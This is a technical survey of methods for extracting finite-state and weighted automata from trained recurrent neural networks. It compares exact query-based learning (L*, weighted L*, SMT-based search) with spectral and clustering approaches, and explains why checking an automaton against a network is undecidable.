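# Exact and compositional methods for extracting automata from neural networks: accuracy guarantees versus scalability

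## What it means to extract an automaton from a neural network

Extracting an automaton means building a small state machine that imitates a trained neural network. The network reads a sequence (letters, words, amino acids, program events) and returns a verdict or a prediction. It computes this with vectors of up to thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. A finite automaton does the same kind of work with a short list of states and a table of moves between them, so people can draw it and software can check it. The idea is almost as old as the networks. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the comparison between the two kinds of machine to work from 1989, and the first extraction method to papers by Lee Giles and colleagues from 1991 and 1992.

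### A recurrent network as a state machine

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads its input one symbol at a time and stores what it has read so far in a vector called the hidden state. The vector starts at a fixed value h₀, and each new symbol xₜ updates it through the same function g, so that hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). When the string ends, a second function f takes the last vector and returns "accept" or "reject". Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, call this combination an RNN-acceptor. A language is any set of strings over some alphabet, and the language of an RNN-acceptor is the set of strings it accepts.

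An RNN-acceptor therefore already has a start state, a rule for moving between states and a label on every state. To be a finite automaton, it would also need a finite number of states. Its hidden state consists of real numbers, and two different strings hardly ever produce exactly the same vector, so in principle it has infinitely many states. A computer makes the number finite by rounding, but a hundred 32-bit numbers can still take up to 2³²⁰⁰ combinations of values. Extraction relies on the assumption that nearly all of this variation makes no difference to what the network does.

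### Deterministic automata, and when two strings share a state

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, one start state, exactly one next state for each state and symbol, and an accept or reject label on each state. DFAs recognise exactly the regular languages.

A machine with two states can solve the parity task on strings of any length. The task is to accept a string of 0s and 1s if it contains an odd number of 1s. The machine starts in the state Even, which rejects, and its other state, Odd, accepts. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 1101, the machine moves to Odd, returns to Even, stays there, and ends in Odd, so it accepts.

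The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result of automata theory, gives the number of states a DFA needs to recognise a language. Two strings u and v lead to the same state of the smallest DFA exactly when, for every string w, either uw and vw both belong to the language or neither does. For parity, 1 and 0111 share a state because any continuation affects both in the same way. Two strings with the same label can still need separate states. For example, the language whose strings repeat the block 10 any number of times contains neither 1 nor 0, but adding a 0 turns the first into 10, which belongs, and the second into 00, which does not. The smallest DFA has one state for each group of strings that are equivalent under this test, and if there are infinitely many groups, no DFA recognises the language.

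A network trained on parity respected these groups. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained an RNN with 100 hidden units on every string of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree, with a separate state for each string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only finitely many remained, and at that point the network began to answer correctly on far longer strings (the tests went up to 10,000 symbols). All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output, so the Myhill–Nerode test permits every merge. Some permitted merges did not happen, because hidden states for short strings can stay separate even when they are equivalent. An extracted automaton therefore often has redundant states, which a standard minimisation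 algorithm removes.

An older theoretical result also supports the bet. Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN that robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to correspond with the language's automaton. The result depends heavily on the robustness condition, and the correspondence need not be one cluster per state. Early researchers sometimes looked inside a successful network for the states of the machine that had generated its training data and did not find them. Jacobsson suggests in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006) that this was probably because the network had learned a larger machine that did the same job.

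### Weighted automata

A DFA can only accept or reject a string, whereas many networks return probabilities. A weighted finite automaton (WFA) instead assigns each string a number, called its weight. It has a vector I of starting weights, a matrix E of transition weights for each symbol, and a vector F of final weights. The weight of a string is the product of I, the matrices of its symbols in order, and F.

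*TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a report on a contest in extracting simple models from trained networks, gives an example with two states. All the weight starts in q₀.

| From state | On reading a | On reading b | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | 1/2 to q₀, 1/6 to q₁ | 1/3 to q₁ | 0 |
| q₁ | 1/4 to q₁ | 1/4 to q₀, 1/4 to q₁ | 1/4 |

The calculation for the string ab starts with (1, 0), the weights on q₀ and q₁. Reading a changes them to (1/2, 1/6). Reading b then gives q₀ a weight of 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24 and q₁ a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 5/24. Multiplying by the final weights gives 1/24 × 0 + 5/24 × 1/4 = 5/96, or about 0.052. Each row of the table adds up to 1, so this is the probability that a process following the table produces ab. In general, a WFA's weights can be any numbers, and the weight it gives a string need not be a probability.

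For a network that sorts texts into classes, the final weight on each state can be a distribution over labels. In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Zhang, Du and colleagues extracted such a WFA, with 42 states, from a network that assigns news items to seven topics. Just before the word "health" in a headline about roasted leeks, 0.89 of the weight was on a state whose most likely label was US news. The word moved 0.44 of the weight to a state that gives the label "health" a probability of 0.94, and most of the rest to a state where "health" is the third most likely label. A reader can trace the effect of one word this way, but could not do so from the raw hidden states.

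### Reasons for wanting the automaton

One use of an extracted automaton is to follow single words through it. Another is model checking, in which software checks whether every possible run of a state machine satisfies a stated property, such as never accepting after a certain symbol. Mature tools for this exist for automata. A property proved for the automaton holds for the network only where the two agree, and Zhang and colleagues warn that analysis of an inaccurate automaton may not apply to the network at all. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues name credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields where someone may have to validate a model before it is used.

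The most concrete benefit of extraction so far has been finding errors in networks. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on simple languages until they scored 100% on the training and test data. A small DFA describes each of these languages, but extraction produced large, tangled automata from some of the networks. This complexity came from the networks themselves, which had not learned the intended rule, and the procedure found strings that they misclassified and that were not in any test set.

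An automaton can also replace the network. Eyraud and colleagues point out that a model that decides like the original but needs less computing power is useful even if nobody can fully explain it.

### Two families of methods

Jacobsson's survey, first published in 2005 and included as the opening part of the thesis, classifies extraction algorithms by the type of machine they produce, how they divide the hidden-state space, and how they generate states to examine. The commonly used names come from an older scheme, which grades methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle called a method "decompositional" if it builds rules neuron by neuron, "pedagogical" if it treats the network as a black box, and "eclectic" if it mixes the two. In 1998, Tickle and colleagues added "compositional" for methods that work on whole groups of neurons,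 such as the complete hidden state.

Compositional extraction groups similar hidden states, treats each group as one state of the automaton, and records which group follows which as the network processes its input. Other authors call it quantisation, clustering or state partitioning. "Compositional" here means that the automaton is assembled from observed transitions between hidden states, whereas in software verification a compositional method splits a system into components and analyses them one by one.

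Pedagogical methods feed strings to the network and learn from its outputs. Their main tool is exact learning, usually with L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud call them "learning approaches" in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, and Dave, Giles and colleagues call them "equivalence query" methods in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024). Only one of the algorithms in Jacobsson's survey was pedagogical. The family grew from 2018, when Weiss and colleagues presented the first version of their work at a conference and Mayr and Yovine published a black-box method that also builds on L*.

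The families overlap. Weiss and colleagues use L* but check the automata it proposes against the network's hidden states, so their method is not strictly pedagogical. Not every black-box method uses L*. One of the two sample programs from the TAYSIR organisers fits a WFA to the network's outputs by spectral learning, which relies on linear algebra. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) instead divide methods into active ones, which get feedback from the network as they go, and passive ones, which need only a record of past runs.

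### The languages that researchers test on

Most experiments use the same few languages. The most common are the seven Tomita grammars, which Masaru Tomita published in 1982. All seven use the alphabet {0, 1}. The state counts below exclude the dead state, a rejecting state that the automaton can never leave. Every grammar except 5 and 6 needs this extra state.

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States |
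|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 1 |
| 2 | the block 10, repeated | 2 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 4 |
| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 3 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 4 |

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains that the seven Tomita grammars are useful because the right answer is known, so an experimenter can compare the extracted DFA with the true one. Although all seven are small, they differ in difficulty. Grammar 1 accepts only one of the 1,024 strings of length ten, so an automaton that rejects everything would agree with a perfect network on the other 1,023. Grammar 5 accepts half of them, and changing any one symbol changes whether a string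 is accepted, so a network has to keep track of every symbol. A high average score over the seven can therefore hide a failure on grammar 5. All seven are toy problems, though, and by 2025 Slimi and colleagues could extract automata with perfect measured agreement for each. They then defined versions that read decimal numbers between −10 and 10 instead of 0s and 1s.

Balanced parentheses, or Dyck languages, pose a different problem because they are not regular. A string with n unclosed brackets needs n closing ones, so by the Myhill–Nerode test each depth of nesting requires its own state, and the full language requires infinitely many. A DFA can therefore be correct only up to some depth. Weiss and colleagues note that some types of RNN can count. A DFA may be unable to express what such a network has learned.

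For more realistic data, researchers use the problem sets from SPiCe, a 2016 contest in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. *Results of the Sequence PredIction ChallengE (SPiCe)* (Balle, Eyraud and colleagues, 2016) lists 15 problems, of which four are synthetic, four are partly synthetic, and seven come from real sources such as English text and protein families. Their alphabets range from 10 to 6,722 symbols. Extraction research has mostly used the smaller alphabets. Zhang and colleagues used ten SPiCe sets with at most 60 symbols, and the TAYSIR organisers used four with at most 66. No true automaton is known for the real data, so an automaton extracted from a network trained on them can be judged only by how well it agrees with the network.

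### What "exact" promises

If the target language is regular and a teacher answers every query correctly, L* returns the smallest DFA for that language, in time polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. Clustering has no comparable guarantee, because two hidden states in the same group may move to different groups on the same symbol, and the automaton then has to ignore one of the moves or turn a definite step into a probability. But clustering needs only a record of the network's runs, and it can handle vocabularies on which L* is impractically slow. A network can reliably answer only one of the two kinds of query that L* makes, so choosing between L* and clustering is not simply a choice between accuracy and scale. A single run shows how the network classifies one string. Checking whether a proposed DFA agrees with the network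 on every string involves infinitely many strings, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable for RNNs in general, meaning that no algorithm can always solve it. Every working method therefore uses a weaker check, such as testing random samples or comparing the DFA with a simplified picture of the hidden states. Weiss and colleagues, who use the second approach, say that a successful comparison does not guarantee that the DFA matches the network. For some networks the DFA grows past 30,000 states before the comparison succeeds, so they set a limit on time or size and keep the last DFA that L* proposed.

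## Learning an automaton by asking the network questions

L* builds a DFA from the network's classifications of strings that the algorithm chooses, without inspecting the network's hidden states. Angluin (1987) introduced the algorithm in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, three decades before anyone used a neural network to answer the queries. L* uses the Myhill–Nerode test, under which two strings share a state if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same classification. L* cannot try every continuation, so it starts with a short list and extends it whenever a counterexample shows that the list is too short.

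### The observation table

L* records the network's classifications in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix, a string that may lead to a new state, and each column belongs to a suffix, a possible continuation. The cell for prefix u and suffix v holds 1 if the network accepts uv and 0 otherwise, so filling a cell takes one membership query. Two prefixes with identical rows look equivalent so far, so L* assigns them to the same state.

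The upper part of the table lists the prefixes that represent states. The lower part lists those same prefixes with one more symbol added, which shows where each transition leads. The table describes a DFA only if it has two properties:

- **Closed:** every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If one does not, some transition leads to a state that the table lacks. L* then moves that prefix to the upper part and adds its one-symbol extensions below.
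- **Consistent:** if two upper prefixes have the same row, they still have the same row after the same symbol is added to both. If they do not, one state would have two different next states for that symbol. L* then adds a column that tells the two prefixes apart.

A closed and consistent table directly defines a hypothesis DFA. Each distinct upper row becomes a state, and the row of the empty string is the start state. A state accepts if its row has a 1 in the column for the empty suffix. From the state of prefix u, the symbol a leads to the state whose row matches the row of ua. L* then submits this DFA to an equivalence query.

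### A worked example: no three 0s in a row

For a network that has learned Tomita's grammar 4 perfectly, the table starts with the empty string ε as its only upper prefix and its only suffix, and with 0 and 1 in the lower part. The network accepts all three strings, so every cell holds 1 and the table is closed and consistent. The first hypothesis has one accepting state, and both symbols loop back to it, so it accepts every string. The shortest counterexample is 000.

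L* now adds the suffixes 0, 00 and 000 as columns. The row for ε becomes 1110, because the network accepts ε, 0 and 00 but rejects 000. The row for 0 becomes 1100, which matches no upper row, so L* moves 0 to the upper part of the table and adds its extensions 00 and 01 to the lower part. The row for 00 is 1000, which is also new, so 00 moves up and its extensions are added below. One of these is 000, whose row is 0000, so it moves up too. Its extensions produce no new rows, and the table is closed.

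| Prefix | ε | 0 | 00 | 000 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | state A (start) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | state B |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | state C |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | state D |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A goes to A on 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B goes to A on 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | C goes to A on 1 |
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D stays in D on 0 |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D stays in D on 1 |

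The upper rows give the remaining transitions. On 0, A goes to B, B to C, and C to D. The DFA therefore counts how many 0s it has just read, and D is the dead state. This automaton is correct, so the second equivalence query ends the run. The table has nine rows and four columns, but its 36 cells represent only 24 different strings because some cells stand for the same string. For example, row 0 with suffix 00 and row 00 with suffix 0 both stand for 000.

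Versions of L* differ in how they use a counterexample. Angluin's original adds 000 and all its prefixes as upper rows. The strings ε and 00 then have the same one-cell row, but adding a 0 to each gives one accepted string and one rejected string. This makes the table inconsistent, and repairing it adds the column 0 and then the column 00. The result is the same DFA, with 27 cells. Weiss and colleagues describe a version that adds just one suffix per counterexample. Here that suffix has to be 00, the only one that separates any rows at first. The resulting hypothesis has two accepting states and still accepts everything, so 000 has to be the counterexample again. This version also ends with 27 cells, but it takes three equivalence queries where the others take two. When the teacher is a neural network, filling a few extra cells is usually better than making another equivalence query, because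 the network cannot answer equivalence queries reliably.

### Why the result is minimal, and when it is not

To prove the guarantee from the previous section, let n be the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language. In the worked example, all upper prefixes have different rows, so for any two of them the table contains a continuation that separates them. By the Myhill–Nerode test, they lead to different states of the smallest DFA, so a hypothesis can never have more than n states. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so the hypothesis reaches n states after at most n − 1 counterexamples. It must then be correct, because another counterexample would give it more than n states.

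The same argument limits the number of cells L* must fill. With k symbols in the alphabet, the finished table has nk + 1 rows. If L* adds every suffix of each counterexample and the longest counterexample has m symbols, the table has at most 1 + (n − 1)m columns. The number of cells therefore grows at most in proportion to n²km. For grammar 4 the limit is 9 × 10 = 90 cells, and the run above needed 36.

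One condition is that the language is regular. Balanced parentheses do not form a regular language, and when Weiss and colleagues extracted DFAs from networks trained on them, each counterexample raised the nesting depth that the DFA handled correctly by exactly one. For a network that is right at every depth, extraction would never end. Strictly speaking, rounding on a real computer makes every network's language regular, but n can then be so large that even a running time polynomial in n is impractical.

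The other condition is that every equivalence query gets a correct answer. If the check on the first hypothesis for grammar 4 tried no string containing 000, L* would return the automaton that accepts everything. Similarly, when Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 54 networks trained on small random DFAs, the check for one LSTM, a common type of RNN, accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. In 36 of the 54 runs, the extracted automaton recognized exactly the language the network had been trained on.

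Half of the guarantee holds even when both conditions fail. L* separates two states only when it has found two strings that the network classifies differently, so the DFA never has more states than the network's behaviour requires. A large DFA is therefore evidence that the network does something complicated, but L* may also return a small DFA for a complicated network if the check stops too early.

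### Cost, and the size of the alphabet

L* is impractical for natural language because its table needs nk + 1 rows. A DFA with 50 states over two symbols needs 101 rows, and with 20 suffixes the table has 2,020 cells. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the same 50 states need 500,001 rows and about ten million cells. If the network takes a millisecond per string, filling the cells one by one takes nearly three hours. Each additional suffix adds another half a million queries, and each additional state adds 200,000. Running many strings in parallel shortens the wait, but the finished DFA still has half a million transitions, too many for anyone to read.

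Most of these queries are about word sequences that no one would write. A DFA must have a next state for every state and symbol, so L* must determine the transition for "the" following "the" as well as for plausible continuations. Clustering methods avoid these extra queries by recording only the transitions that occur in real data.

L* can run out of time on a complicated network even when the alphabet is modest. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct DFA for each Tomita grammar in under two seconds. They then tried a network trained to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 characters. The network had scored 100% on its training and test data. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, built from a table of 5,093 rows, but it could not finish the next DFA within the 400-second limit. The 134-state DFA was hardly better than chance on the training strings.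 Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small DFA to capture.

Merging symbols before learning starts makes the table smaller. In *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning*, Xu et al. (2021) used this approach to apply L* to a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They reduced each pixel to one of two values, cut the image into strips of 28 pixels, and used the sum of each strip as its symbol. This gives 29 symbols, few enough to make L* practical, whereas treating every possible strip as its own symbol would give 2²⁸, or about 268 million. But many strips have the same sum, and the network may classify them differently. A membership query then has no single right answer, so the program runs the network on a few randomly chosen strips with the right sums. L*'s guarantee depends on reliable answers to these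 queries, so it no longer holds. The resulting DFA classified digits better than those that standard algorithms learn from a fixed set of examples, but worse than the network.

### From verdicts to probabilities

Many networks output a probability for each possible next symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) adapted L* to such networks in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*. Their algorithm, weighted L*, produces a probabilistic DFA, in which each state has one next state per symbol, as in an ordinary DFA, and also a probability for each next symbol and for stopping.

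Each cell now holds the probability the network gives to the last symbol of uv, given the symbols before it. The probability of the whole string would not work, because it shrinks towards zero as strings get longer and would make all long prefixes look alike. The first columns are the single symbols and an end-of-string symbol, so every row begins with a complete next-symbol distribution.

Two prefixes almost never get exactly the same probabilities from a network, and demanding equality would give each its own state. Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1. This creates a new difficulty, which their worked example with the symbols a and b shows. The table below omits the columns for b and the stop sign, since they separate only rows that the column for a already separates:

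| Prefix | a | aa | ba |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| aa | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| aaa | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bb | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The row for aaa is within 0.1 of the rows for aa and b, but those two rows differ by 0.2 in the last column. Equality within a tolerance is therefore not transitive, so it does not by itself divide the rows into groups. The algorithm starts with a rough clustering, which puts ε, aa, aaa and b in one group and a and bb in another. It splits off ε, because adding an a to ε leads to a different group than adding an a to aa. It then splits any group in which two rows differ by more than t, which separates b from aa and aaa. This split can break determinism, so a last pass checks for it again. The final automaton has four states: {ε}, {a, bb}, {aa, aaa} and {b}. The probabilities on each state are averages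 over its prefixes, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each prefix.

A counterexample is now a string after which the automaton and the network differ by more than t in the probability they assign to some next symbol. As in Angluin's original algorithm, the learner adds all prefixes of the counterexample to the table as rows. Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples by sampling, so finding none suggests that the automaton and the network agree but does not prove it.

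The method still guarantees that the automaton is deterministic and that, if the network's outputs are probabilities, the automaton's are too. For every prefix in the table, each of the automaton's next-symbol probabilities is within t of the network's, even if someone stops the run early. Each counterexample adds at least one prefix to the table. But the researchers do not prove that the automaton is minimal, and there is no longer a bound in terms of n, because the set of prefixes can grow without end. They capped the table at 5,000 prefixes and 100 suffixes. For seven of the ten networks they trained on SPiCe data, the automaton had between 4,987 and 5,000 states, so its size reflects the cap more than the network.

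The remaining guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because errors within the tolerance multiply along a string. If the network gives each of ten symbols a probability of 0.5 and the automaton gives each 0.6, the automaton rates the whole string about six times as likely. A tolerance of 0.1 also hides most differences between distributions over many symbols. On a SPiCe problem with 20 symbols, the algorithm accepted an automaton with a single state. It found 152 states after Weiss and colleagues halved the tolerance and turned off a filter that skips continuations with probability below 0.01. The filter helps with large alphabets because it avoids adding rows for very rare symbols, but the automaton's behaviour after those symbols is then a guess.

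*An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) presents an exact version for targets without noise. Two prefixes share a state if the row for one is a constant multiple of the row for the other, and the transition weights account for the constant. If some deterministic weighted automaton computes the target, the algorithm terminates and returns a minimal one.

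That condition excludes even some very small automata, such as the two-state WFA in the previous section. After ε, a, aa and aaa, the weight on its state q₁ divided by the weight on q₀ is 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 7/12. The ratio rises towards 2/3 without ever repeating, so no two prefixes in this sequence have proportional rows, and a deterministic automaton would need a separate state for each prefix.

### Spectral extraction from the Hankel matrix

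Spectral extraction handles such cases because it does not require determinism. It uses the Hankel matrix, an infinite table with a row for every possible prefix and a column for every possible suffix, in which the cell for u and v holds the weight of uv. An observation table is a finite piece of this matrix. For the two-state WFA, the corner with the prefixes and suffixes ε, a and b looks like this, in units of 1/96:

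| Prefix | ε | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| b | 8 | 2 | 2 |

No row is a multiple of another, so L* would treat them as three states. But the row for a is half the sum of the rows for ε and b, so only two rows are linearly independent and the matrix has rank 2. In general, by a theorem from the 1970s, some WFA computes a function on strings exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that rank is the smallest number of states such a WFA can have.

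Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018) used the constructive proof of this theorem to extract WFAs from networks in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes.
2. Run the network on every combination uv to fill a block H of the Hankel matrix. For each symbol σ, run it on every uσv to fill another block H_σ.
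3. Write H as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. The number r is the number of states.
4. Calculate the transition weights as E_σ = A⁺H_σB⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The starting weights are the row of H for ε times B⁺, and the final weights are A⁺ times the column of H for ε.

With the prefixes ε and b, the suffixes ε and a, and A = H, this method gives a two-state WFA that assigns every string the same weight as the original. But its transition weights for the symbol a are (0, −1/8) and (1, 3/4), while the original's are (1/2, 1/6) and (0, 1/4). The method recovers the function but not the original states, and a single weight can be negative and have no meaning on its own, which makes the automaton harder to read.

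The recovery is exact and minimal if the rank is finite, the block has the same rank as the whole matrix, and the set of prefixes contains every prefix of its members. It needs no equivalence query, but the rank condition can't be verified from a finite block. There is also no reason to expect an ordinary RNN to have finite rank. Rabusseau, Li and Precup proved in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks Through Spectral Learning* (2019) that WFAs compute the same functions as second-order RNNs with linear activations. These networks multiply the input by the hidden state without the non-linear step that networks trained in practice apply afterwards.

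In practice, therefore, the researcher chooses r. Ayache and colleagues used a singular value decomposition, which orders the independent directions in H by size, and kept between 1 and 100 of them. The result is an approximation with no bound on its error for strings outside the block. Still, on 46 of 48 synthetic problems, with alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols, the best WFA came close to the network in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a set of strings.

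The approximation can also give strings negative weights, which cannot be probabilities, so Ayache and colleagues replaced them with 10⁻³⁰. On data about fuel consumption in trucks, more than 40% of the test strings received negative weights at high values of r, yet perplexity stayed close to the best possible. They explain that the network assigns these strings extremely low probabilities. If so, perplexity barely depends on the WFA's weights for a large share of the test set.

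A large alphabet is also a problem for this method because every symbol needs its own block. With 800 prefixes, 800 suffixes and 33 symbols, the blocks have about 22 million cells, and replacing the 33 symbols with 10,000 words would raise that to 6.4 billion.

L* and the spectral method can also be combined. *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2021), which extends the spectral experiments to 62 data sets, describes a 2019 method by Okudono and colleagues that does this. The method fills a table of weights, builds a WFA from the linear relations between rows, and then uses the network's hidden states to look for a counterexample, which enlarges the table. Counterexamples provide feedback that is missing when the block is fixed. However, Eyraud and Ayache consider it too strict to require exact linear relations when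 the values are noisy, and they see the tolerance in weighted L* as a way to address this.

### Searching for the smallest weighted automaton directly

*SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (Ferreira, Batz and Silva, 2026) replaces the table with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. The automaton's unknown weights are the variables. The learner starts with one state and uses the solver to look for weights that fit all strings queried so far. If no such weights exist, it adds a state. Otherwise, it submits the automaton to an equivalence query and adds any counterexample to the constraints.

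Grammar 4 shows the difference from L*. Suppose the first proposal again accepts everything and the counterexample is 000. A one-state automaton with no transition for 0 can still accept ε and reject 000. When the teacher then returns 0 as a string in the language, no one-state automaton fits all three strings, so the learner moves on to two states. It stops at three, because a nondeterministic automaton can leave out transitions and needs no dead state.

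If the algorithm stops, the automaton is minimal, because the solver has ruled out every smaller one. Ferreira and colleagues prove that it always stops when the weights come from a finite set. They have no proof for infinite sets, but their program learned many minimal automata over them. It produced much smaller automata than an existing algorithm for weighted automata and needed fewer queries.

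The experiments test the method on verification problems with exact weights, such as the minimum cost of reaching an error, and not on neural networks. Rounding a network's probabilities to a finite set of values would guarantee that the method terminates, but the result would depend on the rounding. Like L*, the method also needs a correct answer to every equivalence query.

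## Checking whether the automaton and the network agree

The equivalence query determines how exact an "exact" method is. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, points out that L* and related algorithms return the same automaton for a network if the query finds every counterexample. If it misses one, the learner stops too early, and its output doesn't show the mistake.

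Checking whether two DFAs are equivalent is routine. A program runs both on the same inputs and lists the pairs of states they reach together. A DFA with 5 states and one with 100 can form at most 500 pairs, so the list is soon complete. The DFAs are equivalent exactly when no pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, writes that model checking uses DFAs so widely because these checks run in polynomial time. If a network replaces one of the DFAs, the list may never end, because the network's hidden state may never repeat.

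### Why no algorithm can settle the question

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every RNN, whether it is equivalent to a given automaton. The result covers RNNs that assign weights to strings, have one hidden layer with the ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and calculate with fractions of unlimited precision.

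The proof turns a computer program into a network. It uses an older construction by Siegelmann and colleagues, in which one hidden unit stores a stack of 0s and 1s as the digits of a fraction. Two stacks are enough to simulate any program. The network's initial hidden state encodes the program's input, and each symbol the network reads advances the program by one step. A halting unit stays at 0 until the program halts, then changes to 1.

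The alphabet has only one symbol, a, and each a marks one time step. Marzouk and de la Higuera compare this network with a one-state automaton that stops or reads another a with probability 1/2 each. The network gives the same probabilities as long as the halting unit is 0. When the unit changes to 1, the probability of another a rises to 2/3. The network and the automaton therefore agree on every string if and only if the program never halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether they agree would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

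A distance between two machines is zero exactly when they are equivalent, so no algorithm can compute any such distance for all these networks. It is also undecidable whether a network ever gives a weight above some threshold to a string that a given DFA accepts. This matters for model checking, where the DFA can describe forbidden inputs and the question is whether the network ever accepts one.

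The problem becomes decidable for strings of at most m symbols, because a program can try them all. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this version is EXP-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. They use the same network, this time to encode whether the program halts within m steps. Over one symbol there are only m + 1 strings to try, so the difficulty comes entirely from how large m can be when written in binary, where a million takes just 20 digits. At the lengths that matter in practice, the obstacle is the number of strings. Over two symbols there are about 2.1 billion strings of up to 30 symbols, and trying them all at a millisecond each would take 25 days. Over the 38 characters of the email network in the previous section, the count passes three billion at length six.

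Comparison is slightly easier for networks whose string weights form a probability distribution. Here the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the automaton assign to the same string, and an algorithm can decide whether it exceeds a threshold c. The algorithm lists strings one by one and adds up their probabilities. Once the listed strings account for at least 1 − c of the probability under both the network and the automaton, no remaining string can have a probability above c under either, so no remaining difference can exceed c and the search can stop.

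This result is of limited use because the proof puts no limit on the running time, and an earlier theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network's weights form a probability distribution. The distance can also be tiny when the network and the automaton have no strings in common, if both spread their probability over many strings. For example, if each divides its probability evenly among a million strings, the distance is only one in a million.

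The threshold question is NP-hard for strings of bounded length. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove this by reducing 3-SAT to it. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses, and each string of n 0s and 1s represents one choice of values. They build a probabilistic automaton that gives such a string more probability the more clauses it satisfies, and a network that gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The distance between the two exceeds a certain threshold exactly when some string satisfies every clause. Because the network's probabilities don't depend on which symbols a string contains, the proof also holds for LSTMs and even for networks that store each number in two bits. But this also means that all the difficulty comes from the automaton, which is nondeterministic, so the proof does not cover the deterministic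 automata that L* produces.

These are all worst-case results about networks constructed for proofs. They rule out a check that always works, but not one that works on most networks people train. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is also undecidable for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, and whether an algorithm can tell if a network trained on a regular language recognises a regular language.

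### Why finite precision does not help

One objection to the undecidability proof is that rounding turns every network run on a real computer into a DFA, so the side-by-side check must eventually finish.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the check practical. A network with 50 units of 32 bits has up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ hidden states, and the check might have to visit each of them once for every state of the automaton. Most of these combinations probably never occur, and many of those that do are equivalent to one another, so the smallest DFA for the network may well be tiny, but proving that would require the same infeasible check.

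### The PAC test

The usual substitute for an exact equivalence check is to test random strings. Angluin compared equivalence queries with random sampling in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987), using Leslie Valiant's 1984 standard that the result should be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Mayr and Yovine applied the idea to neural networks in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018). Their program draws strings from a fixed distribution and runs both the network and the hypothesis automaton on each. The first string on which they disagree becomes the counterexample. If they agree on every string, learning stops.

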